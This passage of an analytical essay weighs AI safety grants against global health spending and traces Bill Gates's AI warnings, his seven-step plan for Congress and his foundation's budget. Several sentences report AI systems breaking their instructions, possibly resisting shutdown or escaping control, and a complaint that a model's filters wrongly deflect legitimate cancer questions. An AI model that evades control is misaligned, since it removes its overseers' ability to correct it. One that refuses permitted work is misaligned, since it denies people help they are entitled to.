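A funder can accept all this and still act. The title of a reply to sceptics, *Big bang, low bar*, sums up the principle that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. Someone who thinks the 5% figure is ten times too high still puts the chance at one in 200. That is enough for the first premise, which requires only that the risk be worth taking seriously.

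The second premise is the weakest. Safety grants have had observable effects, for example on the number of trained researchers and the public data on what AI systems can do. These effects are meant to lead to safety, as better clinical notes are meant to lead to healthier patients, but the study in Kano shows that such improvements don't always produce the intended result. Clinical researchers can check by counting treatment failures, but nobody can observe how the decade would have gone without the safety grants.

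The effect could even be negative, since research that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. Funders can reduce this danger, though not remove it, by choosing work with less commercial use, such as independent testing and accident investigations.

The argument that AI safety is neglected is harder to make than it was. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI alone provides more per year than philanthropists were spending on lead poisoning when Coefficient Giving called that problem neglected. AI companies also pay for safety research. Supporters of safety funding reply that companies choose the research that suits them, and that safety funding is still small compared with spending on building stronger models. Both points are fair, but they don't establish that the next $10 million can be spent on good people and projects. Finding these gets harder when a funder's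 commitments nearly triple in a year.

The fourth premise looks obvious, since a global catastrophe would also harm the poor. But a safer model in 2030 would not help a child who dies of malaria this year, and some critics object to the priority the premise implies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention, but quotes the charge that wealthy countries' focus on them means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

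That is a reason to fund malaria work, but it doesn't refute the premise. Poor countries might well suffer most from some disasters. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so its defences against an engineered pandemic would be far weaker. Better clinics would help there too, so some of the foundation's ordinary health work also protects people against misuse of AI.

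### A break-even example

An illustrative calculation, of the same kind as the one for Resolution's grant, puts health and safety grants on one scale. Suppose that a health programme saves a life for every $5,000. A grant of $10 million then saves 2,000 lives. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people, a number that Bill Gates has mentioned. A safety grant of the same size saves as many lives on average if it cuts the chance of that catastrophe by 2,000 divided by one billion, or two in a million. In general:

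required cut in probability = size of grant ÷ (cost per life saved × deaths in the catastrophe)

The answer moves a long way with the inputs.

| Change to the example | Lives the health grant saves | Cut in probability needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2 in a million |
| A life costs $2,000 to save | 5,000 | 5 in a million |
| A life costs $50,000 to save | 200 | 0.2 in a million |
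| The catastrophe kills 10 million | 2,000 | 200 in a million |
| The catastrophe kills 8 billion | 2,000 | 0.25 in a million |
| The safety grant has a one in ten chance of working | 2,000 | 20 in a million if it works |

The chance of doing harm matters just as much. A grant with a 75% chance of cutting the risk by four in a million and a 25% chance of raising it by the same amount cuts it by two in a million on average, which is just enough to break even. If both chances are 50%, the grant's expected value is zero, however many people the catastrophe would kill.

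Critics distrust calculations like these because no evidence could distinguish a risk reduction of two in a million from one of 0.2 in a million, or from none. The safety grant would be as good as the health grant in the first case, a tenth as good in the second, and worthless in the third. A supporter can also justify any grant by imagining a larger disaster. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises so large a reward for your wallet that even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify handing it over.

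Defenders answer that the risk need not be tiny, even if one grant's share in reducing it is. If 500 such grants, totalling $5 billion, cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4.9%, each would have lowered it by two in a million on average. This makes the number easier to believe and is a good answer to the comparison with Pascal's mugging, but the number is still just as hard to measure, because nobody can tell a 5% risk from a 4.9% one. The calculation is useful for showing what a safety funder has to believe, but it gives no reason to believe it.

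The example compares AI safety with an assumed health programme that saves a life for $5,000. No trial has shown that an AI tool for clinics saves lives at that cost or any other, so the foundation's AI grants may do better or worse than the assumed programme.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics believe that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from immediate harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

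The items about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such difference.

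This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But it measures public concern just after people read a few headlines, and the critics are mostly worried about budgets and laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments leave open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) mostly rejects the distraction argument, but accepts that talk of catastrophe could distract if it dealt only with imaginary future systems and played down current harms.

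Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety and to global health both rose in 2026, which provides a little evidence of the kind that the experiments lack. Still, its donors could have put the AI safety money into global health, so there is a trade-off even if nobody is distracted.

### Working with AI companies

Both kinds of funder depend on the companies whose products they need to judge. The Gates Foundation risks being locked in to one supplier, and it might also judge a partner too leniently. Gates told Jerving that his foundation already pays for a ranking of drug companies by their generosity and would "probably do that for the AI companies at some point", which would mean grading firms that give it free services.

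The first Penda study shows how company involvement can slant evidence. Seven of its 18 authors worked for OpenAI, whose model the tool used. The paper reports that patients had not clearly done better, but its abstract omits that result while including the fall in errors. Agweyu's trial, which had no OpenAI authors, reported the lack of benefit in its abstract. The foundation has a practical defence against lock-in, since a clinic can change the model behind a tool like AI Consult, and open-source models further reduce dependence on any one company.

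Safety funders have a harder problem because their donors have invested in AI companies. Cooperating with these companies is useful, since outsiders can't easily find the faults of a system they aren't allowed to examine. But bias in grantmaking is hard to detect. Although an independent trial can expose a bad clinic tool, no trial will reveal that a safety funder quietly passed over a critic of a company it has invested in. Outsiders therefore need to see the funder's investments, its recusal rules and, ideally, some of the proposals it turned down.

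## Bill Gates's warnings and his foundation's spending

The break-even example uses a figure of a billion deaths, which Gates gave in a television interview in September 2026. By then he had talked publicly about the dangers of AI for more than eleven years, and his view of which danger mattered most had changed more than once.

### From 2015 to January 2026

Gates's first warning was about loss of control. Answering questions on Reddit in January 2015, he wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). He expected machines to do many jobs first, which he thought would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he expected them to be intelligent enough to be a concern.

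In March 2023, Gates wrote in *The Age of AI has begun* that the advances of the previous few months, which included ChatGPT, had not made the problem of controlling AI more urgent. Later that month, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful models for six months. In Reuters' *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (2023), Gates said that a pause would not "solve the challenges" and that he found it hard to see how one could work worldwide.

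In May 2023, however, he signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists him under Gates Ventures, his private office, rather than the foundation. Signing it was consistent with rejecting a pause, but the statement expresses more alarm than what he published in July. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, he called it a fair question whether a future AI might want to get rid of people, and replied that people had controlled the threats from major innovations before. According to WRAL TechWire's *Musk announces new AI company* (2023), the dangers he discussed at length were already present or close, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and biased systems.

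In his 2026 annual letter, reprinted in *Read Bill Gates’s 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026), Gates named two big challenges for the next decade: bad actors using AI, and disruption to the job market. He now thought that a small group designing a biological weapon with open-source AI, which anyone can download and alter, was a greater risk than a natural pandemic. He did not name loss of control of AI as one of the two challenges, though he expected AI to exceed human abilities and saw "no upper limit" to its intelligence.

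### The warnings of August to December 2026

His tone changed on 26 August, when he published a long essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. An abridged version, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, covers three dangers. Many jobs will disappear for good, and most of the new ones will need skills that take years to learn. AI will help people do more harm, partly because a model that finds a software flaw for a company to fix can also help a criminal exploit it. AI companions could stunt children's development and replace human relationships. He mentions loss of control only briefly, in a remark that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend".

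Gates went further in interviews, telling GeekWire that the AI industry had once named five developments that would make it stop and think: easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, emotional dependence on machines, mass job losses and loss of control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) also quotes him as saying there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. He was forecasting what will happen if governments do little, and he still expects great benefits if they act.

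Gates has also become more open to slowing AI development. Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, contrasts Gates's 2023 warning against pausing only "the good guys" with his new statement that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI globally. The change is limited, because he still doubts that anyone will produce such a plan.

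In September Gates concentrated on misuse. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him as saying on *Meet the Press* that AI is "powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths". *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, in which he said that AI had crossed the biological and cyber thresholds early in the year. He argued that only nation states could once design a new pathogen, but that small groups with the latest tools now can. The billion-deaths claim describes a possible outcome without saying how likely it is, which a funder would also need to know.

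Gates's statements on loss of control are harder to reconcile. According to the GeekWire podcast, he said in August that he had expected it to be a problem "many years from now", but that "we're seeing lack of control". He cited Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. A month later he ranked loss of control as a longer-term danger, behind the "imminent risk" of misuse. Osmonbekov reports that Gates thinks AI cannot yet seize computers and resist a shutdown.

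Gates was most likely referring in August to existing systems that break their instructions, and in September to hypothetical systems that nobody can switch off. If so, he regards full loss of control as closer than he did in 2023 but still less urgent than a biological attack.

### Seven steps for Congress

Gates's *My open letter to Congress about AI*, published on 4 December 2026, sets out an agenda for the first 100 days of the Congress that meets in January. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, says that Gates rarely demands specific American laws and that his political work has mostly concerned global health. The steps below follow the order in Stan (2026), *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, and the last column gives the main danger each one addresses.

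| Step | What Gates wants | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawmakers and their staff use AI in their own work | None; it spreads benefits |
| 2 | Funded trials of AI in public services, with human help still available | None; it spreads benefits |
| 3 | One office in the executive branch to direct AI policy | All of them |
| 4 | Better tracking of the job market, retraining, and tax rules that favour hiring people | Job loss |
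| 5 | Safety evaluations before release, powers for regulators, and incident reports | Misuse and loss of control |
| 6 | Federal standards for AI companions used by minors, with age checks | Harm to children |
| 7 | Stronger cyber and biological defences, and an early warning system | Misuse |

Step 5 is the closest to what AI safety funders work on. It would require companies to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models. Fried adds that Gates would ban releasing sufficiently powerful models in a form that lets users remove their safeguards.

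Gates told Klein that open-source models could stay free as long as they ran on platforms where governments could check the safeguards. That condition could conflict with the foundation's work adapting small open-source models for African schools, because a classroom without a reliable internet connection needs a model that runs on a local device. Congress could avoid the conflict by defining "sufficiently powerful" to exclude models too weak to help a bioterrorist.

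### Etzioni's criticism

In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to three proposals in the August essay: taxes on AI use and robots, jobs reserved for humans, and new institutions. Etzioni was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation funded by Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft with Gates.

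Etzioni supports the robot tax because an American employer pays payroll tax on a worker every year but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot in the first year. He opposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. He argues that a class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person call centre might use few. Gates wrote that the tax should spare uses that make medicine and education cheaper, but somebody would then have to decide which tokens to exempt.

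Etzioni also points out that the price of one level of AI performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. Revenue from a percentage tax could shrink as prices fell, unless people used far more tokens. A fixed charge would become larger relative to the price. Ten cents per million tokens would have added 0.5% to the 2022 price and more than doubled the 2024 price. The December letter's request for tax rules that favour employment is closer to what Etzioni supports.

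He objects to reserving jobs for humans because there may be nobody to do them. American home care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year, and he cites a forecast of about 765,000 openings annually through 2034. If workers are scarce, reserving care jobs for humans would limit care to the families who can pay the most. He discloses that he sits on the board of ElliQ, which makes an AI companion for older people, so he has an interest in this question.

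Gates is less convincing on institutions. He says that new ones take years to build and that existing agencies can already rule on AI in medical diagnosis or prosecute fraud. That argument works for products already in use, but not for testing frontier models before release, because the executive order that President Trump signed in June made such tests voluntary and barred the programme from becoming a licensing requirement. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," Gates told GeekWire.

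### His financial ties

In the August essay, Gates acknowledged a "potential bias". He still has financial ties to the technology industry, where he made a fortune estimated at more than $100 billion, Pollard reports. He left Microsoft's board in 2020, but as chair of the foundation he works with Microsoft and other AI companies. He says profit does not motivate his views. He also told The New York Times that his wealth and his record as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

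Gates's warnings are more credible because they run against his interest as a technology investor, who would normally gain by playing the dangers down. That interest could still affect which remedies he prefers. His letter endorses proposals from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both partners of his foundation, and large companies can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small rival. But his proposals do not consistently serve these companies, since a token tax would cost them a great deal.

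### Where the spending and the warnings diverge

In the August essay, Gates described two questions as "the world's top priority": how to use AI to make the world fairer, and how to protect the people most vulnerable to its harms. He did not use those words for preventing an AI catastrophe. The foundation's AI programme directly addresses the fairness question. It does much less about protection, beyond checking that the tools it pays for are safe to use.

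Gates has committed 99% of his remaining wealth to the foundation, so its choices will largely determine how his money is used. None of the four parts of its $1 billion commitment is for preventing misuse or loss of control. Pollard described the foundation as focused "less" on safeguards, so it may still fund them through other grants. The foundation announced the commitment only twenty days after Gates's essay, alongside a report that had long been in preparation. The commitment is therefore weak evidence of how the foundation will respond to his warnings, and its next budgets will be a better test.

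The tension between Gates's warnings and his foundation's spending is greatest in biology. The foundation fights infectious diseases, and Gates believes that AI can help a small group make a pathogen "worse than smallpox". Pandemic preparedness, such as disease surveillance and faster vaccine production, helps against both natural and engineered outbreaks, but most of it takes effect only after a pathogen starts spreading. It does not stop an AI model from helping someone design a pathogen, and it does not protect against a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes control.

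To prevent bioterrorism, Gates wants mandatory monitoring of any model that can design new molecules. This would affect the foundation's partners, who plan to screen vaccines and drugs with Anthropic's Claude. He complained to Klein that the filters on Anthropic's strongest models are already too strict and send people with questions about cancer to weaker models. The foundation therefore has a practical reason to fund safeguards that can distinguish vaccine research from bioterrorism.

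### Four ways to reconcile them

In defence of the spending, Gates told GeekWire that he expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce, and that job losses will hit rich countries first. This is reasonable as far as employment goes, since software cannot displace doctors in a district that has none. But Gates also expects telephone support to be among the first jobs affected, and companies have moved a lot of that work to countries such as India and Kenya.

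The better objection is that Gates's defence leaves out misuse, such as an engineered pandemic. If he is right about the billion deaths, his forecast for the poorest countries depends on somebody preventing such an attack.

Another explanation is that safeguards are a job for governments. Gates has said that governments must act, and he called relying on the industry to regulate itself "insane". Only a state can force a company to accept monitoring. On job losses, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) quotes him as writing that "only the federal government has the capacity to respond at the necessary scale". However, it is an inference that this is why the foundation pays for less safety work.

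That explanation is also incomplete, because governments need help to regulate well. Gates says that neither American party is "very knowledgeable" about AI, and that governments lack the kind of expertise they once developed on nuclear weapons. He asked GeekWire what threshold the White House's voluntary tests were meant to examine. Independent researchers could help to answer that, and philanthropists can pay them without any new law. The foundation already does this in health, where it supports both research and the ministries that use the findings.

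Gates has come closest to explaining the split by describing his own role. In his August essay, extracted in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, he promises to use his voice and time to raise AI and equity with lawmakers, world leaders and the people who build models. He will back new national and international institutions, while the foundation promotes beneficial uses, including in Africa. He told The New York Times that AI and global health are the only two issues he will press on every leader he meets. It is again an inference that he means to keep the foundation out of safety work for the sake of its mission, but a natural one, since a charity that has spent 25 years on vaccines has no special skill in judging alignment research.

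Gates has already spent heavily on another global danger, climate change, without relying on the foundation alone. He started a separate organisation, Breakthrough Energy, about ten years ago and wrote in January that he would continue to put billions into climate innovation. His pledge to the foundation limits how far he can repeat this with AI. Keeping 1 per cent of a $100 billion fortune would leave him $1 billion, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Anything much larger would have to come through the foundation or out of his fortune before he hands it over.

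The last explanation, that other funders already pay for safety, is entirely an inference. It is somewhat plausible, because safety funders may already be short of good projects, and the foundation would have to hire people who could recognise good ones. But few other organisations could replace the foundation's spending on speech data for African languages or trials in rural clinics.

But Gates's money would make AI safety less dependent on its few large donors, although it would not remove their conflict of interest, because he has ties of his own. Some kinds of safety work are also less well funded than others. Defences against an engineered pandemic would need vaccine makers and health ministries, and the foundation knows both far better than most AI safety funders do.
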